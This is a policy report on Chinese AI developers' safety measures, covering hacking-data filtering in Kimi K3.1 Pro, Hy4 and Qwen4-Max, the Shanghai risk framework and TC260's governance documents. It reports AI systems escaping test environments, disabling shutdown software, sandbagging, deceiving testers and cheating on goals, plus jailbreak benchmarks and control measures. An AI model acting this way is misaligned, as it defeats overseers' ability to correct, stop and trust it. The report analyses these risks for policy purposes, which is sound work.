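Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, a week after the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI hacking tools. It promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Willison (2026), a software developer who reviews new models on his blog, reports that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. He had never seen a model with open or soon-to-be-open weights come so close to the frontier.

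Moonshot found material on hacking, including exercises in finding vulnerabilities, in two stages of its training. It appeared in mid-training, which comes between pre-training, the first and largest stage, and a model's final tuning. It also appeared in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Moonshot removed the material from both stages and kept general coding, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If that account is complete, the model may still have been trained on hacking material during pre-training.

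Moonshot measured the effect of the filtering by giving the model and a similar unfiltered version an internal test that involves finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. The filtered model scored 81.0 per cent and the unfiltered one 90.5 per cent, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), which notes that nobody had independently verified the results.

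The practical significance of that reduction is hard to judge. If the score is the share of tasks solved, the filtered model solved about a tenth fewer tasks and failed twice as often, on 19.0 per cent of tasks instead of 9.5. The extra failures would matter to an attacker who needs one difficult step to work, particularly if they were on the hardest tasks, but might make little difference to someone automating simple attacks. Moonshot's comparison is still more informative than most safety claims because it isolates the effect of one measure on one ability.

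The filtered model also did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability but did not stop it. British and American government testers had assessed that predecessor, Kimi K3, shortly after its launch in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

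Outside testers have also reported weaknesses in the safeguards of Kimi models, and Moonshot was conducting a review after one such report, according to Mint. These weaknesses make the choice to filter training data more sensible, because restoring knowledge that a model never learned takes more effort than fine-tuning away its refusals. A determined group might still restore that knowledge, and Moonshot does not seem to have reported how K3.1 Pro performs after fine-tuning on hacking material.

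Moonshot also stated a broader aim, not limited to one model, of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is the closest any of the three companies came to a general rule, but it is ambiguous. If the frontier means the best open-weight model, Moonshot's aim resembles DeepSeek's lower threshold. If it means the best model of any kind, as the word "absolute" suggests, Moonshot could publish a model as capable at hacking as any that American companies keep under their own control.

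Under the second reading, a developer would only have to avoid going beyond the absolute frontier, so it could publish a model as strong as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept that model out of general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. In September, in a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic's testers reported that GLM-5.3, which anybody can download, fully hijacked a program in 4 per cent of their trials, compared with 6 per cent for Mythos Preview.

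Moonshot described this as an aim, and reports of the launch do not mention a test for it or a consequence for a model that fails. The aim also covers only cyber misuse. K3 had broken out of a testing environment at the British institute, although Ding and Anderson report that it did not try to breach other companies' websites. Removing hacking material might make such an escape less likely to succeed, but it does not address a model's tendency to attempt one.

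### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent, the company behind WeChat, launched Hy4 on 4 November. It had limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work, such as finding software flaws and helping to fix them. According to Reuters, it filtered out material on developing exploits, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions) and penetration testing. Security teams use all three to protect their own systems, so Tencent gave up some legitimate uses.

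Tencent's distinction between defence and attack is also a fine one, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. Tencent is relying on the ability to find flaws developing separately from the ability to exploit them, as it did in GLM-5.3. A model that finds flaws but cannot exploit them would still save a skilled attacker some work.

At launch, Tencent published conclusions from its tests of Hy4 but no scores. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, by Sunil and Baptista, reports that internal specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed higher risks in helping users break into software or bypass security protections, and judged that it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. "Higher" implies a comparison, but the article does not name the other model. Tencent acknowledged that Hy4 knows a lot about biology but said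 that it is worse than some of the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments, according to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*.

Tencent promised to publish the weights later, along with a report on its safety testing. The report could show what the specialists compared Hy4 with and how hard they tried to draw out its abilities. But publishing it with the weights would leave outsiders no time to object before people could download the model.

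According to Willison, Tencent had already released the weights of an earlier version, the 770-billion-parameter Hy4 Preview, on 29 August. The reports of the November launch do not mention whether Tencent had filtered the preview's training data too. If it had not, an attacker could use the preview instead, and the restrictions on the newer model would protect the public only to the extent that the newer model is more capable.

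Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, said in Hong Kong that month that models' cyber abilities and, soon, their biological ones "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm", Ding and Anderson report. This is the idea behind a capability threshold, but Tencent has not said publicly where it thinks that threshold lies or what it would do on reaching it.

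In October, Tencent disclosed that agents it was using internally to test other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways. Researchers said agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. Tencent found no evidence of deliberate targeting, said its own Hunyuan models were not responsible, and promised tighter controls on agents' internet access. Filtering Hy4's training data would not have prevented this, since other models were involved.

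### Alibaba's Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November and did not release its weights. The company therefore keeps control of the model after launch.

Alibaba also changed the training by sorting the data by the purpose of each task, keeping material on detecting and repairing vulnerabilities and removing material on attacks, according to Singh (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards*. When the model practised software engineering, Alibaba checked its code for security flaws as well as for whether it worked. Those checks should help Qwen4-Max write code that is harder to attack. They do not stop it from helping someone attack other people's code, although companies often present both secure coding and limits on helping attackers as cybersecurity improvements.

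Alibaba added special safety datasets and further post-training to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức, the company says its internal evaluations found no evidence that the model could significantly increase a user's ability to carry out dangerous tasks. On cybersecurity, the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color quotes Alibaba as saying that its internal experts found substantially better defensive ability and significantly stronger protection against offensive use. La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad* notes that nobody had independently verified any of these evaluations.

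Alibaba's claim about biology and chemistry most needs published evidence. At the same launch, the company advertised that Qwen4-Max had designed and refined 24 candidate molecules for Alzheimer's research, using 454 tool calls without human direction. A model that is good at drug design is not necessarily dangerous, because making a weapon involves many other steps. But Alibaba gave details only for the drug-design claim, so readers cannot tell how it reconciled the two.

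Without a published rule, outsiders cannot tell whether Alibaba withheld the weights in November because of the safety review, the market or the government. According to Willison's notes, the company did not release the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max in May, then decided in July to release those of the larger Qwen 3.8 Max. In November it again kept its flagship closed. It may have had good commercial reasons to sell access to its best model, as it had done in May, months before the wave of announcements about hacking.

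Alibaba also plans smaller open-weight versions of Qwen4, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Overnight*. In August, Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters and can run on a good laptop, scored one point below GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. Both of those models are more than 25 times its size. The index does not measure hacking, but the result suggests that Alibaba's smaller open models need their own tests. If Alibaba trains them on the same filtered data, they should also lack some offensive skill, although the company does not appear to have promised to do so.

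| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hy4 | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Moonshot | Tencent | Alibaba |
| Weights | Promised by 4 November | Promised for later | Withheld; smaller open models planned |
| Cyber training data | Hacking material removed from two stages | Defensive material only | Attack material removed |
| Cyber result at launch | 81.0%, against 90.5% without filtering | No sign of higher risk | Stronger protection against offensive use |
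| Chemical and biological result at launch | None reported | No meaningful help with harmful experiments | No evidence of significant help |
| Who tested | Moonshot | Tencent | Alibaba |

### Alibaba's and Tencent's general documents

Alibaba and Tencent also have general AI governance documents, which could in principle contain the rules missing from the launch announcements. Mint describes Alibaba's as a set of principles that include reliability, safety, privacy protection and human oversight, and Tencent's as an AI safety framework covering data, algorithms and operations. Mint mentions no capability thresholds in either.

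There is fairly good evidence that Alibaba has no thresholds for severe harm. The Future of Life Institute found no publicly available safety framework at Alibaba Cloud in its December 2025 index and gave the company a failing grade in that domain, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. The institute still found none in June 2026. CAICT cited some of Alibaba's compliance points as basic red lines, but these fall well short of a threshold for severe harm.

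Tencent most likely has no frontier safety framework, but this is less certain than for Alibaba because neither the index nor METR's list of missing policies covers Tencent. Tencent's document is organised around data, algorithms and operations, so it is probably about securing each part of an AI system, whereas frontier safety frameworks are usually organised around kinds of severe harm. Its details could still include a threshold.

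### ByteDance, Baidu, StepFun and Xiaomi

The SemiAnalysis count included ByteDance, Baidu and StepFun, but The Indian Express gives only totals for the nine companies, so any of the three could have published some of the 31 results. If the finding about dangerous-capability tests is right, none of the three had released a frontier text model with public tests across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks by mid-September 2026.

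Much less is known about Xiaomi. It was not among the nine, so the count does not show whether it has published even a toxicity score. Xiaomi and StepFun were also not among the original signatories of the domestic commitments.

None of the four companies is on METR's list of published policies, which is mild evidence that they have no frontier safety framework. The evidence is a little stronger for ByteDance and Baidu than for Xiaomi, because SemiAnalysis reviewed ByteDance's and Baidu's model cards and technical reports, where a company with a framework would probably mention it.

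### A safer model now, and the next release

The measures for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Hy4 and Qwen4-Max are valuable. Filtering training data gives protection that stays with the weights, unlike DeepSeek's keyword filter for R1. A framework protects nobody until a company acts on it, and a written commitment can weaken before it is tested, as happened when some American companies loosened their promises to pause. Anyone worried about attacks in the winter of 2026 had more reason to welcome Moonshot's filter than another policy document.

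At launch, Moonshot published a number for a dangerous capability, and Tencent and Alibaba published conclusions about their own models' dangerous capabilities. These announcements would probably also improve the companies' results in a second SemiAnalysis count, which could show much more disclosure even though the companies still have no framework.

Suppose Moonshot's next model goes through the same filtering and scores 92 per cent on the same test, higher than the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot has published no rule that determines whether it would release the weights. It could release them on the grounds that an American model scores 95, or keep them private because 92 is too high, and neither decision would contradict what it has said. If Moonshot had published a threshold of 90, it could release the model only by breaking its promise or publicly changing the threshold.

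Tencent could also stop filtering. Customers who defend networks may ask for the penetration-testing skills that Hy4 lacks, and a rival that trains on offensive security material may do better on coding tests. Tencent says it is "committed to a more responsible approach to model training, open-sourcing, and release". It could train its next model on some of that material, with some other precaution, and still fit that description. Because Tencent announced the filter, it would face questions for dropping it, but only if it disclosed the change.

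Each of the three companies published its findings at launch, after deciding to release its model, and all the findings supported that decision. None had said beforehand which tests it would run or which scores would matter, so a company that found something worse could have left it out. DeepSeek's policy, which came less than three weeks after Qwen4-Max, at least ties its tests to a release decision for every later model.

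## Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI: a published Chinese framework

In July 2025, when none of China's leading commercial developers had a frontier safety framework, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, which describes itself as a social enterprise, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. They released it at the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where CAICT and its partners launched their expanded pledge. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Concordia AI's chief executive had called for international agreement on red lines, meaning risks that the world may find intolerable, and red lines became central to the framework.

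### How the framework works

The framework came with a set of test results, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers seven risk areas. The descriptions below follow the updated edition by Liu, Yu and colleagues (February 2026).

| Risk area | What the testers look for |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles; carrying out an attack without human help |
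| Biological and chemical | Hazardous knowledge, skill at fixing laboratory protocols, and failure to refuse dangerous questions |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or of other models |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Pretending to share a developer's aims; picking up unsafe habits and tools |
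| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision |
| Collusion | Several agents working together to trick people out of money or information |

The analysis of each risk starts with three questions, abbreviated as E-T-C, about the deployment environment (where the model runs and what it can reach), the threat source (who or what would cause the harm), and the enabling capability (what the model would have to be able to do). For example, a model that is good at exploiting software flaws poses a small risk in a sealed test environment used only by the company's own staff, but a much larger one if a criminal group can connect it to the internet. DeepSeek's later policy starts from a similar idea.

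The assessors then compare the model with two lines. A red line is a threshold that they consider intolerable. A yellow line comes earlier and serves as a warning that the model is approaching the red one. The two lines create three zones, each with its own consequence:

- **Green:** the risk is manageable, so the developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer has to strengthen its mitigations and control the deployment.
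- **Red:** the developer has to suspend development, deployment or both.

The framework's guiding principle is the "AI-45° Law", named after the 45-degree line on a chart of safety against capability, where the two rise together.

In the first round of tests, no model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were also in the green zone for self-replication and deception, although some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The testers could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said that stronger claims would require more detailed work on how an attack might happen.

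Those yellow results would be awkward for a company that publishes its weights, because the yellow zone requires controlled deployment and a developer can't control a model that anyone can download. On a strict reading, a company that adopted the framework in July 2025 would have had to keep many models private, or at least show that its mitigations still worked after download. A hosted service could meet the same requirement with filters and account checks. The framework therefore restricts an open-weight developer more than it restricts OpenAI or Anthropic, even though it applies the same rules to every model.

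### The tests of February 2026

Liu and colleagues updated five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. They tested thirteen models available by 31 January 2026. Eight came from six Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu) and five from American companies. DeepSeek is missing from the list of tested models, although the text includes it among the model families covered.

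The cyber tests cover two dangers. The first is that a model helps a human attacker. The team measured this with hacking puzzles that each require a particular skill. Models quickly solved the easy and medium puzzles but failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They also tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at learning from their errors.

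The second danger is that a model attacks on its own. The team tested for this with PACEbench, a set of 32 simulated environments built around real, publicly known flaws. Seventeen contain a single vulnerable machine. Seven contain several machines, usually including some without a flaw, so the model must work out which to attack. Five require it to break into one machine and use that access to reach the next, and three put a firewall in front of the target. Each model had up to five attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the multi-machine tasks.

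| Model | Single flaw | Several machines | Chained attack | Firewall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max (Alibaba) | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 (ByteDance) | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.161 |
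| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B (ByteDance) | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Grok 4 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

The best Chinese models were well behind Claude and GPT-5.2 but slightly ahead of Google's. Scores fell as the tasks became more realistic. A model that could exploit a flaw on a single machine often got stuck investigating harmless machines when there were several.

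The write-up contains mistakes. According to the text, no model got past a firewall, but three models received credit for a third of those tasks. Seed-OSS is also described as the weakest model, although Kimi K2 and Grok 4 scored lower. If the text is right about the firewalls, Claude and GPT-5.2 still come first and second, while MiniMax's score falls to about 0.09. The broad ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but it is unclear whether any of these models could defeat a live defence.

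None of the models completed the hardest task, a three-stage break-in across two connected networks. Claude and Gemini got into the first machine and then stalled. Liu and colleagues concluded that current systems could not do this kind of strategic planning. That summer, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in the British and American government tests. The two tests differ, but the January result was clearly a poor guide to what a model released in July could do.

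Results in the other areas were mixed:

- **Persuasion:** newer reasoning models were significantly better than earlier ones at changing another model's opinion. A training method developed by the team reduced the shift in opinion by up to 62 per cent without harming the model's general abilities.
- **Deception:** flawed examples making up only 1 to 5 per cent of the training data were enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. Reducing the share helped only slightly.
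- **Uncontrolled AI research:** agents that build up their own memories and tools continued to cheat on their goals and reuse unsafe tools at a rate the team considered significant. Reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection. Agents that talked to each other on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe.

The deception result matters for open-weight models because anyone can download and fine-tune them. A business that fine-tunes one on its own records could unintentionally make it less honest if those records include a few bad examples.

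All the models in these tests were already available. A framework exists largely to make a developer decide before release whether to hold a model back, and an outside laboratory can warn the public about a released model but cannot make that decision. The framework calls for developers to suspend work in the red zone, but Shanghai AI Laboratory has no power to make Alibaba or Moonshot do so.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

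Concordia AI also set up a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from fifteen developers worldwide, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Models receive scores for capability and for safety, and a risk index in each area. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* summarises the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest risk index reached by any model rose by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biological risks, 31 per cent for cyber offence and 17 per cent for chemical risks.

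The risk indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in the cyber, biological and chemical areas, while Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biological risk. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. Those models are also among the most capable, so safeguards must account for much of their low risk. Reasoning models were much more capable than other models but no safer. Open-weight models, before any modification, were generally about as safe as closed ones.

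The safeguards were often poor. On one benchmark of harmful biology questions, only 15 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of the questions, and 35 per cent refused less than 20 per cent. On another, which used 31 jailbreaking methods, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. On a test of honesty, which Concordia AI treats as an early indicator of loss-of-control risk, just four models scored above 80, and 30 per cent scored below 50.

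A Concordia AI report of 29 May, listed in its *AI Safety in China*, found that by the first quarter of 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This fits the later launches of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Hy4 and Qwen4-Max, whose announced safeguards mainly concerned misuse rather than models that resist their operators. One likely reason is that misuse is easier to work on. A company can delete hacking exercises from its training data, but there is no equivalent material whose removal would make a model accept being shut down.

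Better misuse safeguards did not keep overall risk down. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, so a change in method could account for part of the increase. A real increase is still plausible because models had become much better at hacking by that summer.

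### What the existence of the framework rules out

The Shanghai framework is strong evidence against the idea that the Chinese authorities forbid such documents. A state-backed laboratory would be unlikely to break a ban, and it published the framework at the country's most prominent AI conference. The laboratory also belongs to CnAISDA, a network of safety institutions that has government backing, according to an official of the National Development and Reform Commission. Elmgren and colleagues report that the network's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. Concordia AI reported that CAICT, another state body, has also added frontier risks to its benchmark.

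The framework is weaker evidence about what officials would tolerate from a company. The laboratory discussed dangerous abilities in general and tested other organisations' models, whereas a company publishing a framework would be admitting that its own product might one day help someone build a weapon. Officials could welcome the laboratory's work and still quietly discourage a company from publishing a framework. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 shows that a company could publish one by then, but not that it could have done so in July 2025.

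The case also counts against a lack of expertise as the reason Chinese developers have not published frameworks. The laboratory's team tested for sandbagging, self-replication and autonomous hacking, and used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the work resembled British and American evaluations in both the risks it studied and its methods. Elmgren and colleagues still considered Chinese work on evaluations and safeguards far less developed than that in Britain and the United States, and the errors in the February report are a reason for some caution about the quality of the work. But a company does not need world-class evaluators to say which results would stop a release, and it can hire outside help, as DeepSeek did from Concordia AI.

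The case does not show whether a company that sells models would accept these rules. Shanghai AI Laboratory loses no customers when it puts a Moonshot model in the yellow zone, but Moonshot would lose customers, and the attention that open weights bring, if it delayed a launch while Alibaba went ahead. A research institute can therefore write a strict rule with little to lose, and the document is weak evidence of how a company would weigh the losses from following it.

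### No developer known to have adopted it

No developer appears to have said publicly that it adopted the Shanghai framework, though a company could have used parts of it internally without announcing it. A publication page for Zhou Bowen of the laboratory, on a Tsinghua University site, describes the 2025 test report, which it credits to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), as "adopted by international AI safety institutions". It does not name the institutions, and a safety institution is not a developer. Zhou is also one of the report's authors, and the page promotes his work.

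DeepSeek is the developer most likely to have borrowed from the Shanghai framework. Like the framework, its policy uses red lines and leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek worked with Concordia AI just before publishing the policy. These connections may reflect borrowing, but "red line" is a common term in AI safety, and DeepSeek's four headings are closer to the EU Code's than to the laboratory's seven.

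If DeepSeek did borrow from the framework, it left out the most demanding parts. A model in DeepSeek's middle tier can still be released as a free download, and the company's reported measures for unacceptable risk do not include stopping development.

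## Chinese regulation and state expectations as an explanation

Chinese regulation and state expectations may each help explain why Chinese developers went so long without frontier safety frameworks. The state's binding rules may have directed companies' safety work toward content security, with little attention to risks from weapons or loss of control. Officials may also expect companies to follow the state's rules and prepare for emergencies, and see no need for them to publish rules of their own.

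### Filing a public AI service

Since 15 August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have governed chatbots and similar services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its developer must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The developer submits its assessment report, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions through the CAC's provincial office. Officials can then question the model themselves. The CAC publishes the names of the services it accepts, but not the assessments.

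The standard for the assessment comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which issued its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* in February 2024. A national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025. The document lists 31 risks in five categories:

| Category | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, harmful false information |
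| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, leaking trade secrets |
| Infringing other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy |
| Failing the needs of a particular service | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers in medicine |

TC260 also set pass marks in the 2024 document:

| What the developer checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
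|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so the model has to discuss these subjects acceptably.

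This procedure has some of the parts of a frontier safety framework, including tests, numerical thresholds, and a consequence for failing. Chinese developers therefore already work under thresholds, but the state chose them, and none of the five categories covers how much a model would help someone build a weapon or break into a network. A request for a nerve agent recipe could count as illegal content, but the scoring gives it no extra weight. If 20 of the 1,000 sampled questions concerned weapons and the model answered all of them in full, it would lose two percentage points and could still meet the 90 per cent pass mark.

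Complying with the rules also took effort. To launch in China, a company has to maintain thousands of up-to-date test questions and keywords. No Chinese regulator required similar work on biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a small safety team would naturally do the content work first. DeepSeek's published tests of R1, which were mostly about content, fit this pattern.

### Huawei's DeepSeek-R1-Safe

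DeepSeek-R1-Safe is the clearest example of "safe" meaning content control. Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained this version of R1 to avoid forbidden content. Huawei said the model succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time in ordinary conversation. Its success rate fell to 40 per cent when users disguised their requests through role-play, invented scenarios or coded language.

DeepSeek's own tests of R1 without its filter showed a similar weakness. Huawei did not present its model as less able to help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, and nothing in its description suggests it measured either. The model would be useful to a customer who had to meet Chinese content rules, but someone worried about severe misuse would learn little from its name.

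Part of the confusion comes from the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of accounts of the July 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, explains that the word has more often referred to public safety and social stability. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators described safety as security and control of information. A company can therefore truthfully report a large investment in *anquan* without testing for any of the risks in a frontier safety framework.

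### Weights published abroad

The Interim Measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Uploading a model's weights to a foreign site such as Hugging Face therefore does not by itself require filing.

The rules still affect many of the weights that foreigners download, because most large Chinese developers also run a chatbot in China. If a company trains its model to avoid forbidden subjects, the downloaded weights retain the effects of that training. But the assessment concerns the answers a service gives, so a filter like the one DeepSeek put around R1 can also help a developer pass. Content rules therefore give developers a reason to invest in service-level safeguards, which don't protect an open-weight model when others download it and run it themselves.

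The rules explain what Chinese companies tested better than they explain the missing frameworks. Chinese content rules are not Mistral's home law, yet it had no framework either. DeepSeek published its policy in December 2026 although the content rules had not been relaxed, so they did not make a framework impossible. A company that can write a pass mark for political content can also write one for hacking, but the rules gave it no reason to do so.

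### TC260's framework, from version 1.0 to version 3.0

TC260 also publishes the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which is broader than the filing standard. Its three versions show how state experts viewed severe risks while the companies published almost nothing about these risks.

TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, it was the first Chinese framework to explicitly include a scenario in which humans lose control of AI in the future. The framework does not rule out that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. It came out three months before the domestic commitments, which barely address loss of control.

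Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that it discussed catastrophic risks in more depth, including a warning that extremists and terrorists might use AI to acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. TC260 advised developers to keep sensitive data on these fields out of training. It also added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence to the loss-of-control scenario, and recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

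Sheehan and Singer also called version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The drafters saw that flaws in a base model spread to the models people build on it, and that open weights make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. They proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's site. One section of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did badly in tests, or broke out of a test environment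 into real outside systems. Weeks later, Fangcun found an example of the behaviour TC260 had described: DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash often disabled shutdown software.

TC260 is also more specific about cyberattacks in version 3.0, warning that attackers can direct complex operations in ordinary language and that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal may start an attack without being asked to. It notes that users may remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of open models and that developers cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders have difficulty auditing rules that the developer sets alone.

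Version 3.0 also covers concerns specific to the Chinese state. OhmyNews points out that it lists illegal information that threatens the country's ideological security, and treats supply cuts caused by foreign export controls as a safety risk of AI itself. TC260 still calls the promotion of AI innovation the first priority. Sheehan and Singer judged, in assessing version 2.0, that control of politically sensitive content had driven China's binding rules and would probably remain prominent, which is a reason not to read too much into the new sections.

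Even so, the three versions are evidence that the Chinese authorities understood and cared about severe risks. A company that wanted official support for a frontier safety framework could have cited version 1.0 in 2024. The acknowledgements to version 2.0 list Alibaba and Huawei as contributors, so at least one leading developer without its own framework had helped with a state document on weapons misuse and loss of control.

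### Rules from above

TC260's documents are part of a system in which the state defines the risks and companies carry out its instructions. According to OhmyNews, TC260's framework leads to national standards, which lead to rules for each industry, which shape what a company does. The process can be quick. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks. A company that expects an official standard within a year or two has some reason to wait for it, because its own thresholds might be stricter than the state's or just different.

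Version 3.0 leaves companies with the main responsibility for safety. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, quotes a researcher at a state cyberspace institute who describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators conduct spot checks. All of this can happen without anyone publishing a threshold or a result. An official from a CAC technical centre also told the broadcaster that routine professional testing of safety guardrails and of backdoors in open-source components still needed to catch up.

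The framework is voluntary in law, but companies may not treat it that way. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company, and says companies should therefore meet it first themselves. He adds that doing so voluntarily would earn consumers' trust. That is close to the usual argument for publishing a frontier safety framework, so the Chinese approach leaves room for public commitments, although it makes the regulator a more important audience.

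### Preparing for emergencies

Chinese officials also emphasize responding to AI accidents. The national emergency response plan issued in early 2025 mentions AI safety risks alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. In version 3.0, TC260 calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. The domestic commitments also include preparing an emergency procedure.

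In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that takes the same approach. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that the policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers have to get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it, and users should keep the final decision. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, said would be the first of its kind in the world.

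Emergency measures such as circuit breakers limit the damage once an agent misbehaves, while capability thresholds make a developer decide beforehand whether to build or release a model that could cause the damage. A developer can use both for a model it hosts. Once users have downloaded the weights, however, the developer cannot shut the model down, and an emergency plan can do little more than warn people. The preference for emergency readiness therefore leaves a larger gap in China, where the leading companies publish their weights, than it would in a country whose companies mostly sell access to their models.

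According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China relies on developers' obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. It has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated. Tse told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them.

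### What laboratories told visitors in July 2026

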